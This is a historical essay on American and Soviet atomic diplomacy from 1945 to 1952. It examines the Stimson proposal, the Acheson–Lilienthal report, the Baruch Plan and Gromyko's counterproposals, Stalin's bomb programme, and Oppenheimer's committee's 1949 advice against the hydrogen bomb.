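The senators objected to sharing information without inspection, and the Senate would have rejected any treaty that allowed this. But Truman could have opened talks, because he did not need the senators' approval to write privately to Stalin, and neither Stimson nor Acheson had asked him to reveal any secrets at the start. It is much more doubtful that he could have persuaded Congress to accept a halt in production with no inspectors in Russia.

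### Stimson's premises and the Soviet evidence

Stimson was right about how soon the Soviet Union could build a bomb. It built one in four years, the shortest time he had estimated. But his advisers had assumed that the Russians would get no help, and Soviet spies had already supplied a great deal.

Stimson was too late to head off a secret race. He warned that exclusion would drive the Russians to "feverish activity" and added that this might already have begun. Stalin had in fact ordered his crash programme on 20 August, in response to Hiroshima and not to the quarrels of the autumn. An American offer in September would therefore have had to persuade him to stop an effort he had just ordered. He could have reversed the order, and the project was still small, but there is no document suggesting that he considered stopping it.

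Of Stimson's arguments, the Soviet evidence best supports his prediction that negotiating while flaunting the bomb would deepen the Russians' suspicion and make them less willing to agree. They did become more obstinate in London. But Stalin feared the bomb's influence whether or not Byrnes joked about it, and a friendlier secretary of state would still have represented the only country with the bomb.

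There is less evidence for Stimson's belief that Stalin would respond better to a private offer than to an international scheme. Stalin usually preferred to settle matters with the other great powers and had little patience with small ones, and his diplomats made sure that the United Nations commission answered to the Security Council, where they had a veto. This makes a private approach look sensible, but it does not show that Stalin would have welcomed the offer itself.

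The idea that trusting Stalin would make him trustworthy has the weakest support. In the autumn of 1945 he was scolding Molotov for being too soft on the West, and he tended to see an opponent's concession as a sign that firmness worked. An offer to share scientific knowledge would also have brought him little that his spies had not already given him.

A refusal from Stalin would have done Truman very little harm, but an acceptance would have been more dangerous. Under Stimson's terms, Stalin could have agreed to the halt and kept Kurchatov's laboratory working while American factories stood idle, because the Americans could not see inside the Soviet Union. The damage would have been limited at first, since the American arsenal grew slowly in those years anyway and the impounded bombs would still have been in the United States. Acheson's version included inspection, which would have guarded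 against such cheating but made Stalin much less likely to accept.

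## The 1946 plan for international control

When the United Nations set up its atomic energy commission, the American government had no plan to propose. Byrnes had asked a committee led by Acheson to write one, and the committee, which included Bush, Conant and Groves, gave the job to five consultants. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government agency that built dams and power stations. Oppenheimer was the only physicist, and the other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. On 16 March, after seven weeks of almost full-time work, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) completed *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, which historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

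### An international owner for uranium

The consultants first considered a treaty banning the bomb, enforced by inspectors, and unanimously rejected it. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make the explosive for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what its owners intended to do with the product. The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual workers as well as the accounts. Few able scientists would want such dreary work, and people who only inspected would soon know less than the people they were watching. Each government would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat.

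The consultants proposed to take the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and of thorium, a metal that can yield bomb material once there is uranium to start the process. It would refine the ore, run the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium, and be the only body allowed to do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still do other research, make radioactive materials for medicine and eventually run power stations on "denatured" fuel leased from the Authority. This fuel would contain an additive that made it unsuitable for bombs until someone removed it. They estimated that a country that diverted the fuel from one large power reactor would need two or three years to make a few bombs.

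The plan depended on uranium being indispensable, and the consultants thought no later discovery was likely to change that. They did not expect anyone to reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on earth in the foreseeable future. Even if they were wrong, control of uranium would have covered hydrogen bombs, since each needs a fission bomb to set it off.

Under this arrangement, a national uranium mine or plutonium plant would be illegal whatever its purpose. Inspectors would not have to guess at intentions, because "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". The consultants accepted that a country might hide one step, but thought it could not hide every step from mine to bomb on a scale large enough to threaten anyone.

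They also wanted the Authority to spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries. United Nations guards could not stop a great power from seizing the plants on its own territory, but everyone would see it happen, and other countries would have plants of their own to turn to. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, estimated that a country might have a bomb within twelve months of seizing a plant, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, so the plan offered about a year's warning at best.

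Foreigners would still have had to enter the Soviet Union. The Authority's geologists would have surveyed it for uranium and could have returned to any region when new knowledge justified another search. If the Authority suspected a hidden plant in a place it had no right to visit, the consultants suggested that it take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government to let inspectors in.

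The consultants said that control of uranium had to come first, but left the rest of the timing to negotiation. Acheson's committee stressed in its covering letter that the United States need not stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or even when the Authority began operating, although it would have to stop at some stage.

### What Baruch changed

Baruch was a 75-year-old financier who had advised several presidents. He did not want to be bound by a document that the government had already published, but according to OSTI's *International Control* he eventually accepted most of it and made one major change. The consultants had deliberately left out punishment to avoid suggesting that they mistrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch made punishment central in his speech to the commission on 14 June, published as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He wanted the treaty to fix penalties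 in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating the material for one or seizing one of the Authority's plants.

The United Nations Charter lets each of the five permanent members of the Security Council block such penalties, even those against itself. Baruch insisted that there be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He argued that there could be as little as a year between a seizure and a bomb, which would leave no time for a long debate.

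Baruch was also more definite than Acheson's committee about the order of steps. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and finish transferring its know-how to the Authority only after the nations had agreed on a system of control, put it into effective operation and set up punishments for violations. It would release some information during the talks and more once the Authority existed, and would yield control of its other atomic work in stages. Baruch was slightly more flexible than the consultants on ownership, since he spoke of "managerial control or ownership" and allowed the treatment of mines to vary with local conditions.

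Baruch had asked the country's senior officers for advice. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's military chief of staff, told him to accept no limit on bomb production until the wartime allies had ratified the peace treaties and inspectors had shown that their methods worked. Leahy also wanted automatic punishment by majority vote. Baruch faced pressure from Congress too. According to a State Department record, he told colleagues that Senators Connally and Vandenberg had been most emphatic about proceeding by stages, and that the consultants' plan also included stages.

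The veto clause would have added little to anyone's safety. If the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, a Security Council vote could not have made it stop. The other powers would have had to threaten war or fight one, and they could have done either without the Council by appealing to the right of self-defence. But the clause gave Moscow an objection based on the Charter. In late June James Doyle, a State Department official, told Acheson that it seemed unwise to raise enforcement while the commission was still exploring how control might work.

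### Gromyko's convention

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a draft treaty, which is printed in full in an official Soviet collection on the Marxists Internet Archive. The parties would promise never to use atomic weapons, would stop making and storing them, and would destroy their stocks, finished and unfinished, within three months of the treaty taking effect. They would treat any violation as a grave crime against humanity, and each would pass laws to punish offenders. The draft did not provide for inspection.

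Gromyko's plan left controls until later. He also proposed a committee to consider how to police production, organise control and devise sanctions, according to *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs*, a cable home. But the United States would have had to destroy its bombs or break the treaty before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

The draft also banned only weapons, so a country could have gone on mining uranium, building reactors and stockpiling plutonium for peaceful purposes. The consultants had rejected a simple ban for this reason. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no bombs to destroy, and Gromyko's text would have allowed almost all the work in its atomic project.

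### The vote of December 1946

At first Gromyko defended the lack of inspectors. *Atomic Energy*, a press report in Papers Past, says he told a private meeting at the end of July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation between nations could guarantee control.

By the autumn his colleagues had begun to find this position embarrassing. Holloway describes the change in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a commentary on cables from Stalin's papers. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and Beria that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and seemed to oppose verification altogether. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. On 7 November Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the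 Soviet proposals for not addressing control, and he asked Stalin to let him add permanent control with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later.

Baruch meanwhile pressed for a decision before the end of the year. Acheson supported him on tactics, agreeing with Baruch's aides on 8 November that there was no advantage in taking the easy questions first, according to Lindsay's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1946). On 30 December the commission adopted a report containing the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported in the New York Herald Tribune that the veto over punishments was the only major point of difference. Gromyko had accepted that inspection bodies could make everyday decisions by majority vote.

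But he had also asked the commission to go through the American proposals again, item by item, and the Soviet proposals of June 1947, six months later, made clear how much he wanted to change. They called for an international commission with its own inspectors, who could visit mines and plants periodically, weigh and analyse their materials, and carry out special inspections where they suspected a violation. Governments, however, would keep their mines and plants, and if the inspectors found cheating, they could only make recommendations to the governments or the Security Council. Moscow had accepted inspection but rejected the international ownership on which the American plan was based.

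The ten votes had no practical effect, because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council. The Council sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, follows the talks until May 1948, when the commission admitted a stalemate. The talks ended in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

### Did Baruch want a refusal?

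Some evidence suggests that American leaders did not expect agreement and were not trying very hard to get it. Leahy warned Baruch that other governments would be reluctant to give up the veto. The Soviet collection quotes Baruch's memoirs, in which he recalled urging, "Don't let us be the first to disarm!" Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the administration had given up any hope it had of international control.

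The United States also kept building and testing bombs during the talks. It exploded one at Bikini atoll in the Pacific on 1 July, just over two weeks after Baruch's speech. In a letter to Truman that month, excerpted on History Matters, Wallace listed the tests and the continued production of bombs among the actions that he thought must make Americans seem to be "only paying lip service to peace".

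It is harder to show that Baruch chose his terms in order to be refused. He took most of them from the consultants, who openly wanted a treaty, and both the senators and the military wanted the United States to give up its bombs last. He may also have believed, as many people did after the 1930s, that a treaty without penalties was worthless. He seems to have cared more about whether Americans would trust the terms than whether the Soviet Union could accept them. Wu similarly argues that the whole American side relied too much on a technical plan and paid too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed.

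The consultants also overlooked the Soviet bomb project. Hancock's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Oppenheimer telling one of Baruch's colleagues that the problem was easier because there were "no vested interests outside of our own". But Beria's project was a very large vested interest, and had been a crash programme for months.

### What Stalin would have had to give up

According to the covering letter from Acheson's committee, the Authority would probably have taken over raw materials first, then production plants, then explosives. The table shows what each country would have lost at each stage under Baruch's rule that the bombs would be given up last.

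| Stage | The Soviet Union gives up | The United States gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Talks and treaty | Freedom to refuse outside control later | Some theoretical secrets |
| Raw materials | Its uranium and thorium mines, and the secrecy of its territory | Its own mines and most of its remaining scientific secrets |
| Production plants | Its reactors and enrichment plants, and the right to build more | The plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and its manufacturing know-how |
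| Explosives | Its work on a bomb | Its bombs, its bomb laboratory and its weapon designs |

Stalin would have given up the most at the raw materials stage. The Soviet project was still short of uranium and depended on new deposits. The consultants accepted that the treaty might limit the Authority's freedom to move uranium between countries in its early years, but its staff would still have known where the ore was and how much each country had. A Soviet government that handed over its mines would have needed a second, secret supply to continue building a bomb. In return it would have received American scientific information, much of which its spies had already delivered.

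The consultants reassured American readers that if the plan collapsed at that point, the United States would still have its factories and bombs. Moscow had reason to refuse for the same reason. Kurchatov's first reactor started up five days before the vote, and an international owner of uranium would have had a claim on the reactor's fuel.

The later stages would have favored the Soviet Union more. By then the Authority would have built plants outside the United States, quite possibly on Soviet soil, and the Americans would have been giving up their weapons. A patient Soviet leader might have found that worth waiting for, but he would first have had to trust Washington for several years, with no fixed date for the end of the American monopoly.

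These objections apply to the consultants' version as much as to Baruch's. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) gives the usual explanation that Stalin would accept no plan that limited Soviet sovereignty or might lock in the American lead. It adds that he was close to having his own bomb, but in 1946 he was almost three years away. But being further behind would have made a freeze look worse to him.

### Better offers

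Dropping the veto clause would have been the easiest way to improve the plan. The United States would have given up almost nothing, and the commission might have ended 1946 with fewer open quarrels. But the proposals of 1947 show that the dispute over ownership would have remained. This supports the reviewer of Holloway's book who thought Stalin would have refused the plan even without the clause.

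The United States could also have stopped making bombs during the talks. Baruch's staff took the idea seriously enough that his scientific adviser, the physicist Richard Tolman, wrote a memorandum on it, which Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Weekly Document 14 Tolman on the Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture 1946* (2012) presents. The consultants' plan did not rule out a halt, which would have addressed Wallace's complaint and given Stalin some evidence of good faith. But the United States would still have had its existing bombs and factories, and Stalin would still have had to open his territory and give up his uranium.

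A much larger concession would have been to let countries keep their own nuclear plants, subject to inspection, which is roughly what Gromyko offered in June 1947. The idea was not absurd, since most countries now run their own plants and accept inspectors under the later Non-Proliferation Treaty. An article published by the IAEA, the agency that carries out these inspections, observes that the planners of 1946 would not have trusted such a treaty, and calls their alternative an embryo of world government.

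This offer had the best chance of being accepted in Moscow, but it would have delayed the Soviet bomb much less. Producing plutonium was the slowest part of Kurchatov's work, and he could have done it openly and legally, with inspectors weighing the plutonium from time to time. He would then have needed only to finish a weapon whose design he already had from Fuchs. Stalin also may not have meant the offer seriously. Holloway points out that Soviet leaders had good reason to propose a coherent alternative to Baruch's plan whether or not they wanted an agreement, because they hoped to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

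## Stalin's decision to build the atomic bomb

Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb because, he said, Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". The remark appears in a 2009 book by Gromyko's son, which Holloway quotes in his commentary for the Wilson Center. Gromyko was therefore judging both governments forty years later.

Stalin's orders from 1945 and 1946 are better evidence than Gromyko's memory. They prove that Stalin wanted the bomb and would sacrifice almost anything to get it. But it doesn't follow that he would have refused every agreement to limit it, and the records of his views on agreements are much more limited.

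### The decree of 20 August 1945

The most reliable records are government orders, because officials wrote them at the time for people who had to carry them out. In the earliest, *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942, Wilson Center Digital Archive), Stalin's war cabinet gave the Academy of Sciences until 1 April 1943 to report on the uranium bomb. At the end of 1944 Stalin transferred the work from Molotov to Beria. Radchenko, in *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?*, takes this as a sign that Stalin was determined not to fall too far behind, although the project was still small the following spring.

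Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed the order that made the bomb a crash programme. *Soviet State Defense Committee Edict No. GKO-9887ss/op* (1945), available in English from the Wilson Center Digital Archive, put a Special Committee of nine men, chaired by Beria, in charge of everything from geological surveys to "the development and production of an atomic bomb". Kurchatov and Kapitsa were the only physicists. The others were senior officials and industrial managers, including the head of the state planning agency and the minister for munitions, Boris Vannikov. Vannikov gave up his ministry to run the new First Main Directorate, which would build and manage the plants.

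The committee had its own account at the State Bank. The directorate did not have to register its staff with the financial authorities, and no other organisation could demand information about its work without special permission. The committee had ten days to propose which laboratories, design bureaus and factories the directorate should take over. Beria also received control of all foreign intelligence on atomic bombs. A Wilson Center article describes the committee's authority as "practically unlimited". Only five men received the whole decree, and other officials saw just the points that concerned them.

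More orders followed while diplomats were preparing for talks on international control. On 9 April 1946, about three weeks after Lilienthal's consultants finished their report, the government issued *USSR Council of Ministers Order No. 805-327ss/op* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1946), which founded the weapons laboratory that became the Soviet equivalent of Los Alamos. On 21 June, two days after Gromyko proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons, another order set out the laboratory's work on two such weapons. *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1946) identifies them as counterparts of the plutonium bomb tested in New Mexico and the Hiroshima bomb. The order calls them "jet engines" to hide what they were.

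This timing makes it hard to believe that Stalin expected Gromyko's treaty to come into force, but it does not prove that he would have rejected every treaty. A government that hopes for an agreement may keep working on a weapon in case the talks fail, and the Americans were also testing bombs while they negotiated. The August decree contains no reasons and does not mention diplomacy, so historians have to look elsewhere for evidence of what Stalin thought an agreement could offer him.

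### An hour with Kurchatov

The next most reliable sources are notes by people who attended the meetings. The most important are those Kurchatov wrote by hand, for himself, about an hour he spent with Stalin, Molotov and Beria on the evening of 25 January 1946. They met a month after the Moscow conference had agreed on a United Nations commission. Smirnov published the notes in 1994.

Stalin told Kurchatov that small-scale work was a waste of time and promised the "broadest, utmost assistance". He did not want Kurchatov to look for cheap methods. He worried that scientists lived badly and were too modest to notice, and said that even after such a war the state could give several thousand people a very good life, with country houses and cars. He wanted to make full use of German experts, equipment and factories. The notes also record misgivings about whether four leading physicists, including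 Kapitsa, were working for the good of the country.

Two English translations of Kurchatov's 1946 notes disagree about whether Stalin was in a hurry. The fuller one, *Notes on the discussion between I.V. Kurchatov, lead scientist for the Soviet* (Kurchatov, 1946), has Stalin telling Kurchatov to work "quickly in the crude basic manner", because all great inventions, such as the steam locomotive, were crude at first. The other, *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (Kurchatov, 1946), has him saying it was "not necessary to carry out the work quickly". The first is almost certainly right, because the remark about the locomotive makes sense only with that version. But a historian who had only the second could have argued that Stalin was willing to wait.

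Kapitsa was the closest Soviet counterpart to Bohr. According to Carnegie Quarterly, he wrote to Molotov that seeing atomic energy only as a means of destruction was as absurd as seeing electricity mainly as the power for the electric chair, and he wanted countries to develop its peaceful uses together. Late in 1945 he complained to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but not read the score. By the middle of 1946 Kapitsa had lost his place in the project. He survived, which most of Beria's critics could not expect to do, but nobody with his views remained close to the decisions.

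### Uranium and 600,000 people

The resources Stalin committed are also evidence of his intentions, and nobody could have faked that evidence for posterity. In the autumn of 1945 the worst shortage was uranium. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that the search began as "kind of a panic". The Russians knew of undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and of a mine at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia that could not supply much. Hundreds of geological parties searched as far away as Siberia and North Korea. The Central Asian mines used prison labour, and according to Holloway very few of the prisoners went free even after serving their sentences.

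Soviet intelligence also knew that the Americans were trying to keep uranium away from the Soviet Union. At the end of the war, American troops had removed about a thousand tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany due to pass to Soviet occupation. Groves had ordered the bombing of a plant near Berlin that made uranium metal for the German project. When Baruch proposed in June 1946 that an international authority control the world's uranium, Soviet leaders had good reason to see this as a continuation of the same policy.

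Official figures for 1951 show more than 600,000 people working on the project in some way:

| Work | People, 1951 |
|---|---|
| Mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly East Germany | about 200,000 |
| Prospecting and mining in the Soviet Union | more than 100,000 |
| Construction | more than 200,000 |
| Weapons laboratory, enrichment plants, plutonium production and similar work | about 100,000 |

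Six years earlier the project had perhaps a thousand workers. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens and devastated European Russia, and the country badly needed these workers to rebuild houses, farms and railways. Holloway calls the project an enormous exercise of political will.

The figures, however, come from two years after the first Soviet test, when the government was expanding the arsenal and working on a hydrogen bomb. They show how far Stalin went once the programme was running. In August 1945 he had promised resources but spent very little of them, so he would have given up much less by stopping then than in 1949, when he had plants, mines and a tested weapon.

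### Stalin's two aims

According to Holloway, Stalin wanted his own bomb as quickly as possible after Hiroshima, and until he had one he wanted to stop the United States from getting any political benefit from its monopoly. He expected Washington to use the bomb to shape the peace to its advantage, and he feared this far more than an attack.

The evidence for the second aim is good, because Stalin put it in writing at the time. During the London conference of September 1945 he cabled Molotov that the Allies were trying to break his will and that he should "display complete adamancy". Later he said that the Soviet Union would achieve nothing serious if it gave in to intimidation or seemed unsure of itself. In 1946 he told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves.

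Stalin had some grounds for confidence because Moscow knew from Fuchs that the American stockpile was tiny. The Carnegie summary of Holloway's book gives nine bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and fifty-six in 1948, far too few to defeat a country the size of the Soviet Union. Holloway also finds that Washington never worked out a clear strategy for using the bomb to win concessions. Stalin was preparing for a more deliberate campaign of pressure than he faced. His toughness then helped persuade Western governments that he was an aggressor, and cooperation broke down sooner than he probably expected.

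Any agreement to halt work on the bomb conflicted with the first aim, but the second gave Stalin a reason to negotiate whether or not he wanted a treaty. His diplomacy at the United Nations is therefore hard to interpret. In the cables of late 1946, he accepted inspection, corrected the wording of resolutions and warned Molotov against amendments that would fail. He might have done this because he wanted a treaty or only because he wanted to win the argument.

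### The war Stalin expected

Stalin did not think the United States was about to attack him. On 14 November 1945 he told Władysław Gomułka, the Polish communist leader, that talk of a coming war was rubbish, because agitation for peace had disarmed the Western armies. According to *Gomulka's Memorandum of a Conversation with Stalin* (Gomulka, 1945), he added, "Not atomic bombs, but armies decide about the war." He said it was a different matter whether the Americans and British would want another war in thirty years or so.

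The memorandum is a fairly strong source. Werblan, in *The Conversation between Władysław Gomułka and Josef Stalin on 14 November 1945*, thinks Gomułka probably wrote it himself, since it was among his private papers and, like his other notes, records only Stalin's side of the talk. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Meeting of J.V. Stalin with V. Gomulka and G. Mintz* (1945) shows that Stalin also sent Molotov his own account for the inner circle that day. But Stalin was trying to reassure a nervous ally, and would hardly have told him if the bomb frightened him.

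He gave other people a similar forecast. In July 1945 he told the Chinese premier, T. V. Soong, that Germany had recovered within fifteen to twenty years of the Treaty of Versailles, and that Germany and Japan would rise again. In a speech of February 1946 he said that the Soviet Union would need at least three five-year plans to prepare for "all contingencies". According to Holloway, Stalin was following Lenin's theory that rivalry between capitalist powers leads to war, and expected the next war to draw in the Soviet Union after twenty or thirty years. He demobilised the army while investing heavily in rockets, radar and jet aircraft as well as the bomb. He did not begin to think war might come sooner until the Korean War.

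If Stalin wanted the bomb for a war around 1970, a pause of three or four years would have done his defences little harm. His hurry came from the American monopoly, which an agreement could in principle have addressed. But he had much less reason to accept a permanent ban, because he would have had to trust it to last through a world war that he thought capitalism would eventually produce. He expected to fight Germany and Japan, among others, in that war.

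Radchenko goes further and argues that Stalin was not very impressed by the bomb as a weapon and wanted it mainly as a symbol of great-power status. He cites the remark to Gomułka and reports by Soviet visitors to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, including one in which the ambassador to Japan played down the damage. But according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, Molotov circulated the ambassador's report to Stalin on 22 November, eight days after the conversation with Gomułka, which weakens part of this argument. Stalin may have heard the same from military intelligence, which also had men at the sites, but he may equally have been belittling a weapon he did not have. The amount he was spending on the bomb suggests that he took it very seriously, whatever his reason.

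### Craig and Radchenko's case that no deal was possible

Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted a bomb even if Truman had given up all thought of atomic diplomacy, because the weapon would still have counted in the balance of power. In their 2008 book, Craig and Radchenko go further, arguing that neither government could have accepted effective international control. Their argument, as two reviews present it, has three parts.

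Stalin had decided to build the bomb at any cost, and he gave the United Nations talks only a "semblance of cooperation" (Bischof 2010, in *The Nuclear Age*), knowing that he could stop them with his veto. Bischof's review also describes an episode in which Stalin listened to Maxim Litvinov, a relatively moderate former foreign minister, and made concessions on control, but Craig and Radchenko think these were tactical. The Times Higher Education review, *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2009), is blunter, remarking that there were no Henry Stimsons in Moscow.

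The second part concerns Truman. Early in 1946 the public learned that a defecting clerk, Igor Gouzenko, had exposed a Soviet spy ring in Canada. After that, supporting any plan that relied on trusting Moscow would have ruined the president politically. Craig and Radchenko suspect that FBI director J. Edgar Hoover leaked the story to wreck international control. They regard Baruch's plan as an offer that nobody expected the Soviet Union to accept.

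Their third argument is that because a few hidden bombs could decide a war, neither side could tolerate even a 1 per cent chance that the other would cheat. Only an international government with power over both could have removed that risk, and neither would give up its sovereignty to one. According to a summary by the Rising Powers Initiative, partial measures "would protect no one".

The first two arguments are strong for 1946, although the second also means that Truman's politics blocked a deal regardless of what Stalin wanted. The third is overstated. Lilienthal's consultants and Stimson were both willing to accept some risk of cheating. The danger of cheating also depends on how many weapons the other side has. A dozen secret bombs would have been decisive against a disarmed country in 1947, but would matter much less to a country that kept hundreds of its own. The argument is therefore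 strongest against plans to abolish the bomb and weak against limits on numbers, which states later accepted without being certain that no one was cheating. The *Times Higher Education* reviewer suggests that the 1946 effort may have failed simply because it came too early.

Radchenko's later article argues that in August 1945 Stalin still wanted to cooperate with Truman and to have each side respect the other's gains under the Yalta agreement. On 16 August Stalin asked Truman to let Soviet troops occupy part of Hokkaido, the northern island of Japan, and Truman refused on the 18th. Soviet commanders had planned the landing for the 24th and could have carried it out easily, but Stalin called it off two days beforehand. He signed the decree on the Special Committee in the middle of that week, so he could order the bomb and make a real concession to the United States at the same time. Radchenko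 nevertheless concludes that Hiroshima made the Cold War "practically inevitable", because the threat implicit in the bomb destroyed Stalin's willingness to cooperate. His more recent book *To Run the World*, which ChinaTalk's *The Soviets Bid for Global Power* introduces, follows the Soviet leaders' pursuit of power and recognition through the rest of the Cold War.

### From "he ordered a bomb" to "he would have refused every deal"

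Stalin would not have refused every deal. He would presumably have signed the convention that Gromyko proposed on his behalf in June 1946, which did not provide for inspection. The useful question is whether he would have accepted, and kept, an agreement that an American president could also have signed.

Nobody tested whether Stalin would have accepted a different plan. He never received Stimson's offer, and the Baruch Plan, which he did receive, came through a public commission and would have had the United States give up its bombs last. In November 1946 the American ambassador told a Soviet deputy foreign minister that Truman was interested in controlling atomic energy, and asked to see Stalin, but he offered no terms. Stalin's refusal of the Baruch Plan is good evidence that he would have refused similar plans, but weaker evidence that he would have refused one that dealt first with the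 American monopoly, which worried him most.

Stalin had committed little to building a bomb before Hiroshima. On 8 August 1945, twelve days before the decree, Harriman told him that it would be a great thing if the Allies could keep the discovery and apply it to peaceful purposes. In the American record published in The Open University's *How did the USSR react to the bombing of Hiroshima?*, Stalin agreed that this would mean the end of war and aggressors, but said that "the secret would have to be well kept". He may have meant a secret shared by the three allies, or he may have been making polite conversation, since he did not mention what his spies had told him. The remark is too slight to support either interpretation.

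The greatest difficulty is that hardly any sources record Stalin's private reasoning. Holloway explains in the Cold War International History Project's *Soviet Nuclear History* (1994) that sources on the bomb's effect on Soviet foreign policy are much poorer than those on the project itself. Memoirs are the weakest sources. A volume of recollections about Kurchatov published in 1988 never mentions Beria, and Holloway found Gromyko's memoirs disappointing and thought they should be used with caution. Unverified stories have also been repeated as fact. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books wrote that Stalin and Beria had a list ready of scientists to arrest if the test failed, but Holloway said in 2018 that nobody had ever found such a list and that he did not believe it existed.

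Holloway called his own analysis of Stalin's nuclear policy "inevitably incomplete and provisional", a phrase that Conquest quotes with approval in *The Project*. The review *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb* criticises him for assuming that Stalin made every important decision alone, and so saying little about politics among the leaders. If others did influence Stalin, an agreement was probably less likely, because Beria had a vast new organisation to protect and Kapitsa was out of the project.

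Despite the gaps, the two possibilities are not equally likely. Russian archivists have published many papers on the project, and no known document shows Stalin considering whether to stop. Quotas on atomic production were the only partial limit to reach his diplomats in these years, and a Soviet draft directive of November 1948 dismissed them as useless without a ban on the weapons.

### Which alternatives the evidence rules out

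| Claim about what might have happened | What the Soviet evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Without Hiroshima, the Soviet Union would not have worked on a bomb | Ruled out, because the work began in 1942 |
| A friendly approach in September 1945 would have reached Stalin before he decided | Ruled out, because he had signed the decree three weeks before Stimson wrote his memorandum |
| Stalin would have stopped for good while the United States kept its bombs for several more years | Very unlikely, because ending the monopoly was his main reason for hurrying |
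| Stalin would have stopped for good if the Americans had disarmed first and inspectors had entered both countries | Unlikely, though nobody offered it |
| The two countries would have built the same weapons with less hostility | Possible, given his restraint over Hokkaido and his exaggerated fear of American pressure |
| Stalin would have accepted a limit once he had a bomb of his own | Not settled by anything from 1945 or 1946 |

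The last claim needs separate evidence because the Soviet test of August 1949 ended the American monopoly that had driven the crash programme. If Stalin had wanted only to escape American pressure, he might then have been easier to bargain with. According to Khrushchev's memoirs, the test did not make Stalin feel secure. Holloway thinks this is plausible because the Soviet government kept the test secret and made misleading claims once it became public. The test also alarmed Washington while the Soviet Union still had almost no atomic weapons for its defence.

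## The proposed ban on testing a hydrogen bomb, 1949–1952

The Soviet test set off an argument in Washington about a weapon that nobody knew how to build. On 5 October 1949 Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, told his fellow commissioners that it was time for a "quantum jump", and that the Super might deserve as much talent and money as the first atomic bombs had received. The physicists Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez were soon lobbying for it, as was Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. The commission asked its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, for an opinion. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October and all opposed a crash programme, but they disagreed about whether the United States should renounce the weapon unilaterally or invite other countries to renounce it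 too.

### What Oppenheimer's committee advised

The General Advisory Committee (1949) opposed developing the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", but supported other work on nuclear weapons. It wanted the Atomic Energy Commission to look into building more uranium and plutonium plants, to develop atomic bombs for the battlefield, and to test the "booster", a fission bomb that burns a little fusion fuel to make the fission more efficient. It thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the Super within five years. The members objected to the Super because it would be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs, and they thought any use of it would kill enormous numbers of civilians.

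They also doubted that the country needed it. Six of them estimated that a Super would release 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an existing bomb but destroy only 20 to 100 times the area. These ranges fit the standard rule that the area a blast destroys grows roughly with the yield to the power of two-thirds. A hundred ordinary bombs could therefore destroy about as much ground as the largest Super the six had in mind. The United States then had around 170 bombs, according to History News Network's *On the Eve of Destruction*, an extract from an essay by Rhodes.

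Building the Super would also have slowed the growth of that stockpile. The 1949 design needed tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that would have to be made in the same reactors that produced plutonium. Rhodes writes that making a kilogram of tritium would have meant giving up 75 atomic bombs. That figure looks too high, because one neutron makes one atom of either material, and a plutonium atom weighs about eighty times as much as a tritium atom. A kilogram of tritium would therefore have displaced some 80 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about thirteen bombs of the Nagasaki type. Either way, the committee could argue that the Super would divert material from proven weapons to one that might not work.

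The six, who included Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted the United States to promise never to build a Super, whatever the Russians did. They hoped this would set an example by putting some limit on "the totality of war". If the Russians built and used one anyway, the United States could retaliate with atomic bombs. But the six gave no reason to expect Stalin to follow the example. Bundy, who admired both men, wrote in The New York Review of Books that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever produced a solid reason.

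Oppenheimer was later unsure how absolute the promise had been. At his 1954 security hearing, which Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* excerpted, he said that the members had told the commission their opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent". When his questioner read him the sentence in which the six said that a super bomb should never be produced, Oppenheimer agreed that this opposed the whole programme and not just a crash effort.

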